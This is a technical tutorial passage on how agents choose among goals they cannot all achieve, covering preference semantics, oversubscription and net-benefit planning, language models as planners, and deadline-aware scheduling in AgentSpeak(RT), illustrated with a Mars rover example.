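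The number of corrections grows quickly with the number of goals. Four goals form six pairs and twenty form 190, and some effects may depend on three or more goals at once. Listing a value for every possible set would make corrections unnecessary, but with twenty goals the list would have over a million entries. Researchers have therefore developed formal languages for describing preferences compactly. Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues compare several of these languages in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, examining which preference orders each can express and how much space it needs.

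Sometimes a better description of the goals removes the interaction. The operators could replace "take a sample" and "seal the tube" with the single goal of having a sealed sample, and give that goal its own weight.

### Goals as preferences, other things equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) define in decision-theoretic terms what having a goal implies about an agent's preferences. They first argue that an agent with a goal need not prefer every outcome that achieves it to every outcome that doesn't. A hungry monkey whose goal is to get bananas may get them quickly or slowly, may slip on a peel, and may or may not win the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many outcomes without them.

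Under their definition, a condition is a goal if, whatever else is true, an outcome where it holds is at least as good as the otherwise identical outcome where it doesn't. Other facts can therefore make a goal irrelevant but not harmful. A condition is a *strict goal* if, in addition, the outcome where it holds is better in at least one of these comparisons.

Whether a condition counts as a goal can depend on how the agent describes outcomes. Wellman and Doyle give the example of someone who wants to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If the description treats wearing a raincoat and being in the rain as separate facts, wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because it is sometimes better and sometimes worse than not wearing one. The person could adopt it as a goal only for when it rains, or adopt the more basic goal of being dry.

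The definition also implies that, given only a list of goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal that the other achieves and everything else is the same. Wellman and Doyle prove that nothing more follows when every combination of the described features is possible. The rover therefore can't tell from the list alone whether G1 is better than G4, since that comparison requires ranks, or which of the two sets to choose.

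It also qualifies the earlier principle that adding a goal makes a set better. Achieving G3 as well as G1 takes four more hours of battery, so not everything else is the same. The principle holds if unused charge has no value at the end of the day, as the example assumes. If the rover needed the charge to keep warm overnight, the operators would have to include keeping warm among its goals or subtract the value of the charge from the value of G3.

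Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone do not determine rational action. An agent also needs to know how strongly it prefers each goal and how the goals interact. They are wary of assigning each goal a constant utility, because this assumes that preferences are far more regular than the ordinary idea of having goals implies. The objection applies equally to strict priority, which is a weighted sum with very unequal weights.

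Their analysis also shows that dividing a goal into parts, as planners often do, is risky, because two conditions can be a goal together without each being a goal separately. A rover that has opened a sample tube but can't collect a rock may be worse off than if it had left the tube closed. Wellman and Doyle still want planners to use goals, because a goal gives the search a direction and a simple test for when to stop. They treat goals as a useful approximation to preferences that would take an agent too much computation to work out in full.

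### Combining several rankings

The operators' single ranking may be a compromise. Scientists might rank the rover's options by what they would learn, engineers by risk, and managers by cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives a small example of why such rankings can be hard to combine. Three people rank the alternatives A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no best alternative.

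The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Doyle and Wellman adapted his theorem to artificial intelligence. Their subject was default reasoning, in which a program draws plausible conclusions from rules that have exceptions, and the rules often conflict. They treated each rule or criterion as a ranking of the possible results, and asked whether any general method could combine the rankings while meeting five conditions:

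1. Whatever the individual rankings are, the method produces an overall ranking that is consistent (if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A).
2. If some criterion favours A over B and no criterion favours B over A, the overall ranking puts A above B.
3. The overall comparison of A and B depends only on how the criteria compare A and B, and not on other alternatives.
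4. No single criterion determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.
5. If any criterion can compare A and B, so can the overall ranking.

With three or more alternatives, no method meets all five conditions. Doyle and Wellman also show that if a method meets the conditions on consistency, agreement and irrelevant alternatives, one criterion must dominate wherever the method resolves conflicts. Other criteria can decide a comparison only when the dominant one ranks the alternatives equally, which amounts to strict priority between criteria.

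The theorem doesn't support strict priority for the rover's four jobs as they stand, because each job is either finished or not, so each goal divides outcomes into only two classes. For criteria of this kind, counting always gives a consistent ranking and also meets the other four conditions. So do weighted sums, as long as no goal outweighs all the others. The theorem requires criteria with more levels, and Doyle and Wellman show that three are enough, because three-level criteria can put three alternatives in every possible order. If jobs could be unfinished, partly finished or finished, and the rover knew only the order of those levels for each job, the impossibility result would apply.

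The agent can avoid this problem by using numbers, but it has to be able to compare both the sizes of differences within one criterion and amounts across criteria. Doyle and Wellman point out that the first ability alone doesn't help, and that the second alone still leads to almost dictatorial methods. With both, the agent can add up weighted scores. But somebody has to supply the scores, which Doyle and Wellman call "an intolerable specification burden". They suggest that a program might learn useful numbers from experience.

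### Strict priority or weights?

The main advantage of strict priority is that operators don't have to assign numerical weights to goals. They may be sure that G1 matters more than G2 without knowing whether it matters 1.2 times or three times as much.

Its results are also easier to predict. Suppose the agenda contained only G1, G2 and G3, with weights of 10, 8 and 6. The best feasible set would be G1 and G3, which scores 16, against 14 for G2 and G3. Now the operators add G4, a one-hour job with a weight of 3. The best set becomes G2, G3 and G4, which scores 17, so adding the least important job makes the rover drop the most important one. If the weights are right, this is the correct decision, but few operators would expect it. This can't happen under strict priority, where a new goal can displace only lower-ranked goals, as long as adding it doesn't make other combinations feasible.

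The disadvantage is that a tiny gain on a higher goal outweighs any gain on the goals below it. If G1 took all ten hours, the rover would do only G1, even if G1 were just slightly more important than G2 and the rover could have achieved G2, G3 and G4 instead. The problem is worse for goals that the agent can achieve to different degrees. If the top goal were to take as many photographs as possible, and strict priority applied to each extra photograph, the rover would keep taking photographs until its battery was empty.

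Small changes in the ranking can also have large effects. If the operators thought G1 and G2 almost equal and changed their minds about which came first, the rover would switch from pursuing G1 and G3 to pursuing G2, G3 and G4. Operators who rank goals don't have to estimate weights, but a close judgement about rank has as much influence as a clear one.

Doyle and Wellman object that strict priority is too rigid. Lower-ranked criteria can't override a higher one, even if they all agree. A fixed order also can't represent a criterion that should dominate in some situations and give way in others. And to add a newly discovered criterion, a designer has to work out in advance how it should fare in every conflict with the existing ones.

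An agent can combine the two rules by sorting its goals into tiers, with strict priority between tiers and weights within each tier. The rover's operators might put keeping a safe battery charge in the top tier, because no amount of science would compensate for losing the rover, and put the four jobs in the tier below. They would then need weights only for the jobs, which they are willing to trade off against each other. They would also have to define a safe charge as a fixed threshold. Otherwise the rover would do no science, because skipping a job would always make it slightly safer.

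## The planner: finding plans when not every goal can be met

Each rule for ranking sets of goals assumes that the agent already knows which sets are feasible. The rover could work this out by adding up battery hours, because each job required a fixed number. Usually an agent has to find a plan before it knows how many resources a goal will use, and that amount can depend on which other goals it pursues.

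### The classical planning problem

*Classical planning* is the simplest kind. It assumes that the agent knows its situation exactly, that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and that every action has a predictable result. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define a problem of this kind by five components:

- F, a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the rover is on the ridge"
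- I, the facts that are true at the start
- O, the actions available to the agent
- G, the facts that have to be true at the end
- c, a function that gives each action a cost of zero or more

A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has a list of preconditions, Pre(a), a list of facts it makes true, Add(a), and a list of facts it makes false, Del(a). The agent can execute a in state s only if s contains everything in Pre(a). The next state is then

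s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

which means: remove the facts that the action makes false and add those that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can execute one after another from I, ending in a state that contains all of G. The cost of the plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

Suppose that the six hours for G1 consist of a two-hour drive to a ridge and four hours of work there. The planner would need these two actions:

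| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the ridge | Rover at base | Rover on ridge | Rover at base | 2 |
| Do job 1 | Rover on ridge | Job 1 finished | Nothing | 4 |

If the rover starts at its base, the lowest-cost plan for G1 is to drive to the ridge and do job 1, for a total cost of 6.

Real problems are much harder because the number of possible states doubles with each added fact. Forty facts allow more than a trillion states. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, cite Bylander's 1994 proof that deciding whether a plan exists, or whether one exists within a given cost, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time needed may grow exponentially. "Complete" means that a fast method for planning would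 give a fast method for every problem in the class, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* also lists finding the shortest plan and finding the cheapest plan as PSPACE-complete.

These results describe the worst case. Planners often do well in practice because they estimate how far each state is from the goals and explore the promising states first. One common estimate comes from a simplified problem that ignores everything actions make false, so after driving from its base to the ridge, the rover counts as being in both places. A planner can solve this problem quickly and use the cost of the solution as the estimate. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) describes the method in detail.

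### When the goals don't all fit

A classical planner has to achieve every fact in G. If the rover's operators put all four jobs in G and forbid plans of more than ten hours, no plan exists, so the planner reports failure and the rover stays at its base with a full battery. If they leave out the limit, the planner returns a sixteen-hour plan, and the battery runs out partway through. The rover will have finished only the jobs that came first in the plan, which may not be the important ones, because the planner doesn't order jobs by importance.

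In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004), Smith pointed out that NASA constantly faced this problem. Space telescopes receive many more requests for observations than they can carry out, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than it can reach. Most planning systems failed unless they could achieve the whole goal.

The operators can't rerun the planner on every smaller set of goals, because a long agenda has far too many subsets and each one is a new planning problem. Researchers have therefore built planners that treat goals as soft, so that leaving one out loses value but doesn't make the plan invalid. Planning with soft goals has two main versions. In what follows, u(g) is the value of goal g and c(π) is the cost of plan π.

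*Oversubscription planning* sets a limit b on cost and looks for the plan that achieves the most value within it:

maximise Σ u(g) over the goals that π achieves, subject to c(π) ≤ b

*Net-benefit planning* has no limit. It subtracts the cost of the plan from the value of the goals:

maximise Σ u(g) over the goals that π achieves, minus c(π)

Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, show how these two problems relate to classical planning and to a fourth kind, cost-bounded planning:

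| | The plan must achieve all the goals | The plan may leave goals out |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost is better | Classical planning | Net-benefit planning |
| Cost must stay within a limit | Cost-bounded planning | Oversubscription planning |

Domshlak and Mirkis complain that authors often call several of these problems "oversubscription planning", which makes it hard to tell what a given method can do. Van den Briel and his co-authors introduced the term "partial satisfaction planning" in 2004. Benton and colleagues, who also use that term, treat it and Smith's as names for one problem seen from two perspectives. Smith stressed that the agent lacks the resources to achieve all its goals, while van den Briel's group stressed that a goal may not be worth the resources it takes, even when the agent has enough of them.

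The two formulas can give different answers. In an example from Domshlak and Mirkis, a truck starts at A and can drive to B, then to C. Two packages at B should go to C. Driving one leg, loading a package and unloading a package each cost one unit, and the budget is four. Delivering one package uses the whole budget (drive, load, drive, unload), and delivering both would cost six. The best oversubscription plan therefore delivers one package.

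A net-benefit planner would never deliver only one package. If a delivered package is worth v, delivering one gives v − 4 and delivering both gives 2v − 6. When v is more than 3, delivering both is best, and when v is less than 3, the truck should stay where it is. The first package takes four units to deliver, but the second takes only two more, because the truck is making both drives anyway.

The rover shows the same difference. With the weights 10, 8, 6 and 3 from the previous section, G2, G3 and G4 are the best set for a ten-hour battery. To use net benefit instead, the operators have to decide how many points an hour of battery is worth, because values and costs must be in the same units. At one point an hour, every job is worth more than it costs, so the rover should do all four, but they take sixteen hours. As the value of an hour rises, the rover drops G3 at 1.5 points, leaving twelve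 hours of work, then G2 at 1.6, leaving seven, and then G1 at about 1.67, leaving one, so no value makes it choose G2, G3 and G4.

Oversubscription planning suits the rover because its battery provides a fixed amount of charge, and any left at the end of the day has no value, while net-benefit planning suits a delivery company that can buy unlimited fuel but pays for every litre. Some agents need both a limit and a penalty. If driving also wore out the rover's wheels, for example, its operators could subtract a penalty for the wear from the value of the goals and still keep the ten-hour limit.

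### Turning soft goals into hard ones

Keyder and Geffner showed that an ordinary planner that can handle action costs can solve net-benefit planning problems with soft goals. They rewrite the problem so that every goal is hard and the lowest-cost plan for the new problem contains the best plan for the old one. This removes the need for a new kind of planner that chooses goals and finds plans at the same time.

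The rewriting works like this:

1. For each soft goal g, add a new hard goal, "g is settled".
2. Add a free action called *end*. The agent can use its ordinary actions only before *end* and the new actions in steps 3 and 4 only after it.
3. For each g, add a free action *collect(g)*, which settles g and is available only if g has been achieved.
4. For each g, add an action *forgo(g)*, which settles g, is available only if g has not been achieved, and costs u(g).

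The planner now has to settle every goal, either by achieving it or by taking a penalty equal to its full value. The *collect* and *forgo* actions for a goal use up a shared precondition, so each goal is settled only once. The *end* action prevents the planner from collecting a goal too early. For example, if one soft goal were for the rover to be at its base in the evening, a planner without *end* could collect that goal in the morning, before the rover left.

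To see why the method finds the best plan, let π be the ordinary part of a plan and π′ the whole plan, including the new actions. Let U be the total value of all the soft goals. Only the ordinary actions and the *forgo* actions cost anything, so

c(π′) = c(π) + (value of the goals not achieved)
= c(π) + U − (value of the goals achieved)
= U − (net benefit of π)

U is the same for every plan, so a plan with a lower cost in the new problem always has a higher net benefit in the old one.

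With the weights 10, 8, 6 and 3, U is 27. If an hour of battery costs one point, the rover's main options look like this:

| Goals achieved | Cost of the work | Cost of forgoing | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| G1, G3 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| G2, G3, G4 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| All four | 16 | 0 | 16 | 11 |

In every row, the total cost and the net benefit add up to 27. The plan with the lowest total cost does all four jobs. It solves the net-benefit problem, but a rover with ten hours of battery can't use it.

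*Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions* (Katz, Keyder and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to a budget by keeping two totals. The planner minimises the total penalty for forgone goals and only has to keep the total battery hours within the limit. Doing all four jobs would incur no penalty but take sixteen battery hours, so the planner rules it out. Among the options that fit, doing G2, G3 and G4 incurs a penalty of 10 and doing G1 and G3 incurs 11, so the planner chooses the larger set, as it should with these weights. The operators no longer have to convert battery hours into penalties.

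Katz and colleagues also propose a version without *collect* and *forgo*. It adds the value an action destroys to that action's cost and subtracts the value it creates, so finishing job 1 would have a cost of −10. This version adds no actions to the problem, but the planner must handle negative costs, which can make the search harder.

The rewriting can also handle goals whose combined value is more or less than the sum of their separate values. Keyder and Geffner extend it to combinations of facts and to conditions the agent should avoid, so the operators could include the corrections for pairs of goals from the previous section.

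### Does the rewriting work in practice?

Keyder and Geffner tested their method on 180 problems from the net-benefit part of the 2008 International Planning Competition. The best ordinary planner, given the rewritten problems, solved 78 optimally, compared with 71 for the best planner designed for soft goals. The gain was largest for one family of planners. Its soft-goal version had solved only 49 because it computed a separate optimal plan for roughly every possible subset of the goals.

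In a second test, with 110 problems, the planners only had to find as good a plan as they could in thirty minutes. LAMA, a widely used classical planner, produced the best plan (or tied for it) on 97 of the rewritten problems, while the best of three soft-goal planners did so on 34 of the originals.

Benton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They built two versions of their planner, and the one that handled soft goals directly did better than the one that converted them to hard goals. Keyder and Geffner blame two details of the second version. Its cost estimates guided it so poorly that it ended up forgoing every goal. It could also settle the goals in any order. Ten goals can be settled in more than three and a half million orders, all with the same cost, and a planner can waste a lot of time comparing them. Keyder and Geffner's implementation fixes one order in advance.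 Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method's success depends on the planner that runs it.

Oversubscription planning has been slower to benefit from classical methods. Domshlak and Mirkis explain why by treating planning as a search for routes on a map where each place is a state. Solving a net-benefit problem, once it is rewritten, means finding the cheapest route to a single destination. Solving an oversubscription problem means finding the cheapest routes to every state that has some value, discarding those that exceed the budget, and picking the most valuable state that remains. Domshlak and Mirkis therefore used *branch and bound*, a method that keeps the best plan found so far and abandons any line of search that can't beat it even on an optimistic estimate. In *A\* Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning*, Katz and Keyder later used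 the two-account version to solve such problems optimally with A\*, the standard algorithm for finding a cheapest route.

Net-benefit planning is in the same complexity class as classical planning, PSPACE. Using a more detailed measure of complexity, *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* finds strong evidence that net-benefit planning is harder than finding a lowest-cost plan when all costs are positive whole numbers. It also finds that allowing zero-cost actions makes finding a lowest-cost plan substantially harder. The rewritten problem is of this harder kind, because *end* and *collect* both cost nothing. For problems with moderate budgets, *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) finds that oversubscription planning becomes easier if all goals have the same value and all actions the same cost, but net-benefit planning does not.

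### Why the agent can't choose its goals before planning

A simpler method is to choose the goals first, using a table of resource needs like the rover's, and then ask a planner to achieve them. This works only if the resources one goal needs don't depend on the other goals.

So far, the time the rover needs for several goals has been the sum of the times for each goal. Now suppose that job 2 is on the same ridge as job 1, so the five hours for G2 include the same two-hour drive, plus three hours of work. The rover can do jobs 3 and 4 anywhere. A plan for G1 and G2 together includes only one drive, so it takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 hours instead of 11.

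| Goals | Hours if planned separately | Hours in a single plan |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G3 | 10 | 10 |
| G2, G3, G4 | 10 | 10 |
| G1, G2, G4 | 12 | 10 |

The set {G1, G2, G4} now fits into ten hours, and it is better than both of the others under every rule in the previous section. It differs from {G2, G3, G4} only in having G1 in place of G3. Compared with {G1, G3}, it has G2 in place of G3 and adds G4. The operators don't need weights to see this, and "as many goals as possible" no longer conflicts with "most important first". But an agent that chose its goals by adding up their separate hours would have counted twelve hours for this set and rejected it before its planner could find the shared drive.

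Smith's rover has the same problem. It has 8 units of energy. Collecting a sample at one rock takes 7 units, photographing that rock takes 5, and photographing a second rock takes 5. Any two of these figures total more than 8 because each includes 4 units for the drive from the starting point, which the rover needs to make only once. At the first rock, the sample takes 3 units and the picture 1, so the rover can do both using exactly 8 units, including the drive. It could also photograph the first rock, drive to the second using 2 units and photograph that one, again using 8 in total.

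Goals can also be harder to achieve together than separately. In an example from Benton and colleagues, a truck carries three packages, and four places each need one. The truck can make any three of these deliveries, but not all four. An agent that checked its goals two at a time would find no conflict, select all four and give its planner an impossible task. Benton and colleagues note that in the worst case, choosing the right goals can be as hard as the whole planning problem.

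Smith chose the goals with a simplified model that includes travel, the most important interaction. The model is the *orienteering problem*, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from cities on a road network. The cities become rocks and experiments, the prizes become scientific values, and the petrol becomes the rover's energy. The solution suggests which goals to pursue and in what order, and a planner then works out the details. The planner is still necessary because the simplified model leaves out other interactions. For example, two experiments may both require the rover to extend its arm, which it only has to do once.

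Smith tested this on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks, with up to three experiments at each rock. The resulting plans were typically 10% to 30% more valuable than those from a fairly sophisticated greedy method (one that makes the best-looking choice at each step). Choosing the goals took 0.3 seconds on the hardest problems. The advantage was larger when the valuable rocks were far apart and disappeared when the rover had plenty of energy. Smith describes these experiments as preliminary. The program couldn't yet identify automatically which interactions to include.

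Adding interactions to the simplified model quickly increases its size. If an instrument needs energy to warm up, the model has to contain every location twice, once with the instrument cold and once with it warm. A second such instrument doubles the number again. If the designer included every interaction, the simplified model would be as large as the original problem.

Going down the list in order of importance can still work if the agent tests each new goal by planning for it together with the goals it has already taken. With the shared drive, the rover takes G1 (6 hours), adds G2 (9 hours), finds that G3 doesn't fit and adds G4 (10 hours). The proof in the previous section applies here because dropping a goal never makes the remaining ones infeasible. The method runs the planner once for each goal, which takes much less computation than trying every set, but each run may be a hard problem.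 It finds the best set only under strict priority. With weights, the planner has to compare sets as it searches.

Benton and colleagues' planner does this for net benefit. Because all its goals are soft, any executable sequence of actions is a valid plan, even the empty one. The planner starts with the empty plan, estimates for each state it reaches which further goals would be worth the actions needed to reach them, and records each better plan it finds. If it has to stop early, it returns the best plan so far, which is useful to an agent whose planning time is also limited.

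People who plan real missions often don't have a final list of goals at the start either. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith argues from experience with the Mars Exploration Rovers that planning has to be part of a repeated process that begins before the goals are settled. Scientists who learned that jobs 1 and 2 share a drive might well look for a third job on the same ridge.

### Language models as planners

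Classical planners need a formal description of every action, which takes expertise to write. Large language models accept ordinary language, so they could be much easier to use as planners. But several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the models of the time couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report very different results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the exact problems couldn't have been in the models' training data. The domains include stacking blocks, delivering packages and coordinating planetary rovers. Each model received a formal description of the problem and had one attempt, without tools. They checked every plan with VAL, a program that tests whether each action is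 possible and whether the plan reaches all the goals. They compared the models with three leading classical planners, which had thirty minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. A revised version of the paper adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

Some models may rely on familiar words without following the logic of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues therefore also gave the models a version in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

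| Planner | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with names scrambled (of 360) | Rover problems solved, normal names (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 16 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 11 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 6 |
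| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best language model solved 68% of the problems, slightly more than the best classical planner's 65%. Some of the problems were much larger than those in an earlier benchmark, which used at most five blocks and plans of at most sixteen steps. This one had up to 477 blocks, and GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps.

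Scrambling the names hurt the newest model least. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names, which is hard to explain by memory.

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. On the rover problems, the closest to the example used here, Gemini solved fewer than half as many as LAMA. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

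The test also differs from the rover's situation in what it counts as success. A plan had to achieve every goal, and any valid plan was good enough, however much time or other resources it used. Suppose a model planned for G1 and G2 by driving to the ridge, doing job 1, driving back to base, driving to the ridge again and doing job 2. The test would count that plan as a success, but if every drive takes two hours, the plan takes 13 hours and the rover has only ten. The models did sometimes plan wastefully. For problems with blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch, even if parts of them were already in place. A planner with a fixed budget achieves fewer goals if it plans this way. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model would choose well among goals when it can't achieve them all.

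A validator can confirm that a plan works, and adding up the costs will show whether the plan fits the budget, but neither check can show that no better set of goals was feasible. A language model's failure to find a plan for G1, G2 and G4 also doesn't prove that there isn't one. A classical planner with enough time and memory can settle both questions. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the best plan, and they know of no method that guarantees an optimal plan using a language model alone.

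Language models also need far more computing power. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically needed seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A rover with a 133 MHz processor couldn't run such a model, though its operators on Earth could. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of planner. For example, a language model could turn the scientists' requests into a formal problem, and a classical planner could then look for the plan. The operators would still have to check the translation, because the planner can't find a shared drive if the formal problem omits the fact that two jobs are on the same ridge.

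## The scheduler: choosing which plans to run and in what order

The scheduler decides which of the planner's plans the agent carries out, and when. The order of the rover's four jobs didn't matter when all of them were due at hour 10, but it does once their deadlines differ.

AgentSpeak(RT) is a programming language for BDI agents whose scheduler uses both importance and deadlines. Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan (2011) introduced it in *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* as an extension of AgentSpeak(L). "RT" stands for real time, meaning here that the right action counts as a failure if it comes too late.

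### Deadlines, priorities and time estimates

An AgentSpeak(RT) agent responds to events, such as a user request or a change in its beliefs about its surroundings. For each event, it picks a suitable plan from a library that programmers wrote in advance. That plan becomes a candidate intention with the event's deadline and priority.

Deadlines are strict, so finishing late is worth nothing. Priorities are whole numbers, and higher numbers mean greater importance, unlike the ranks on the rover's agenda, where 1 is the top. By default, the deadline is infinitely far away and the priority is zero.

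The scheduler also needs an estimate of how long each plan will take. Since this usually varies, each plan has an *execution-time profile*, a curve that gives the probability of finishing successfully within any given time. The developer chooses a confidence level, α, and the scheduler uses the time at which the curve reaches α. With α = 0.9, it reserves enough time for the plan to succeed in nine cases out of ten. With α = 1, the agent commits only to work that is certain to finish on time.

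Vikhorev (2011) gives a formula for these curves in his doctoral thesis, *Real-time guarantees in high-level agent programming languages*. If a plan is certain to succeed eventually, the probability that it finishes within time t is

α = (t / p)^k, for t up to p

where p is the longest the plan can take and k sets the shape of the curve. One of his examples is a plan for checking all the systems of a nuclear power station, with p = 60 minutes and k = 0.35. The check has about a 90% chance of finishing within 45 minutes. When k is less than 1, the plan will probably finish well before its maximum time, like a delivery robot in an empty corridor. When k is greater than 1, the plan usually needs most of that time, as it would in a corridor full of obstacles. A third parameter limits the probability for plans that may fail however long they run.

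### Importance decides admission, deadlines decide order

In every cycle, the scheduler goes through these steps:

1. Start with an empty schedule.
2. Consider the intentions one at a time, from the highest priority down.
3. Keep an intention if the schedule is still feasible with it, and otherwise drop it.
4. Sort the intentions that remain by deadline, with the earliest first.

The agent then carries out the next step of the first intention in the schedule.

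To test whether a schedule is feasible, the scheduler lists the intentions in order of deadline and checks that each would finish in time. If rⱼ is the remaining time for intention j (its estimated time minus the time already spent on it) and dᵢ is the deadline of intention i, the condition is

now + r₁ + r₂ + … + rᵢ ≤ dᵢ, for every i in the schedule

Suppose an agent has three jobs at hour 0:

| Job | Priority | Hours needed | Due at hour |
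|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The scheduler considers A first and keeps it, because A would finish at hour 4 and is due at hour 9. It then tries adding B. If the agent runs the plans in order of deadline, B would finish at hour 3 and A at hour 7. Both would be on time, so the scheduler keeps B. Adding C would make the order B, C, A, with finishes at hours 3, 6 and 10. A would be an hour late, so the scheduler drops C. The agent does B first and then A.

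C loses its place in the schedule because it would have made a more important job late, even though C would have finished on time. B runs before A even though A is more important. If the agent had done the jobs in order of importance, B would have finished at hour 7, three hours late.

The scheduler has to check only one order, *earliest deadline first*, because it meets every deadline if any order does. Suppose an order meets every deadline but runs one job immediately before another that is due sooner. If the two are swapped, the job due sooner finishes earlier than before, so it is still on time. The other job now finishes when the job due sooner used to, which was by the earlier of the two deadlines and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps puts the jobs in order of deadline without making any of them late. The argument assumes that the agent does one job at a time and could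 start any of them now.

Because the scheduler starts again in every cycle, a new event can displace work that the agent has already begun. Vikhorev and colleagues illustrate this with a trading agent that bids in auctions for its clients and sometimes for itself. At time 1000 it has three possible bids:

| Bid | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| For client 1 | 20 | 20 | 1100 |
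| For client 2 | 15 | 20 | 1010 |
| For itself | 10 | 50 | 1060 |

The agent drops the bid for client 2, which would take 20 units of time when only 10 are left. It can finish the other two on time, and starts with its own bid because that one is due first. At time 1030, client 2 asks for a bid in another auction, with priority 15, a deadline of 1065 and 20 units of work. The agent's own bid also needs 20 more units. The agent can't finish both on time, so it abandons its own bid after completing 30 of the 50 units. The scheduler subtracts the time already spent when it tests feasibility, but it gives no extra priority to a job that is nearly done.

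### What the algorithm guarantees

Vikhorev and colleagues prove that the scheduler always produces a *priority-maximal set* of intentions. Such a set meets three conditions:

- The set is feasible.
- Adding any of the excluded intentions would make it infeasible.
- Each excluded intention is either infeasible on its own or conflicts with intentions in the set that have at least the same priority.

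In the example, A and B form a priority-maximal set. A and C meet the first two conditions, since A would finish at hour 7 and C at hour 3, and there is no room for B as well. But they fail the third, because B is compatible with A and outranks C.

The proof follows the scheduler's order of work. When the scheduler rejects an intention, the schedule contains only intentions with the same or a higher priority, so the conflict must be with those. Intentions it adds later only use up more time, so they can't make room for the rejected one.

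If every intention has a different priority, there is only one priority-maximal set, and it is the best feasible set under strict priority. If some priorities are tied, there can be several, and the scheduler may choose a worse one, as the rover did when it happened to take G1 before an equally important G2. Vikhorev and colleagues chose not to search for the best set because that is a hard combinatorial problem that a real-time scheduler doesn't have time to solve.

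Vikhorev and colleagues also prove two theorems about how quickly the agent reacts. The first is that one cycle never takes longer than some fixed time, and the second is that the agent therefore responds to any event within twice that time. The limit is doubled because an event may arrive just after the agent has checked for new ones, and the agent then deals with it in the next cycle. Responding here means choosing a plan or deciding to ignore the event, so the limit doesn't include the time needed to carry out the plan.

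These results assume limits on the number of possible beliefs and goals, on how far ahead a deadline can be, and on how long a single action can take. They also assume a minimum time for any plan. For example, if no deadline is more than ten hours away and every plan takes at least an hour, the schedule can never contain more than ten intentions. AgentSpeak(L) offers no such guarantee. It handles one event per cycle, so if it favours one type of event and events of that type keep arriving, it may never get to the others.

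AgentSpeak(RT)'s guarantee of a quick response also depends on its plan library, because programmers did most of the planning beforehand. Looking up a ready-made plan takes little time, but constructing a new plan for each event would mean solving the planning problem of the previous section, which can take exponential time.

### Is a queue of 90% estimates 90% safe?

The last of the theorems states that, in a static environment, each intention succeeds with probability α, but this doesn't hold for the schedule as a whole. If A and B each have a 90% chance of success and their delays are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. For ten jobs it is only 35%. To have a 90% chance of completing all ten, the developer would need a confidence level of about 99% for each. Delays with a common cause, such as cold weather that slows everything the rover does, can make jobs more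 likely to succeed or fail together. The chance that both A and B succeed can then be as high as 90%. It can't be lower than 80%, however their delays are related.

The theorem holds even for the last job in the queue because AgentSpeak(RT) drops any job that exceeds its estimated time, so the next job never starts later than planned. Without this rule, any earlier job could make the last one late. Suppose B runs before A, and each finishes within its estimate 90% of the time and takes ten hours otherwise. If B took ten hours, A would miss its deadline before it could start, so A would succeed only 81% of the time.

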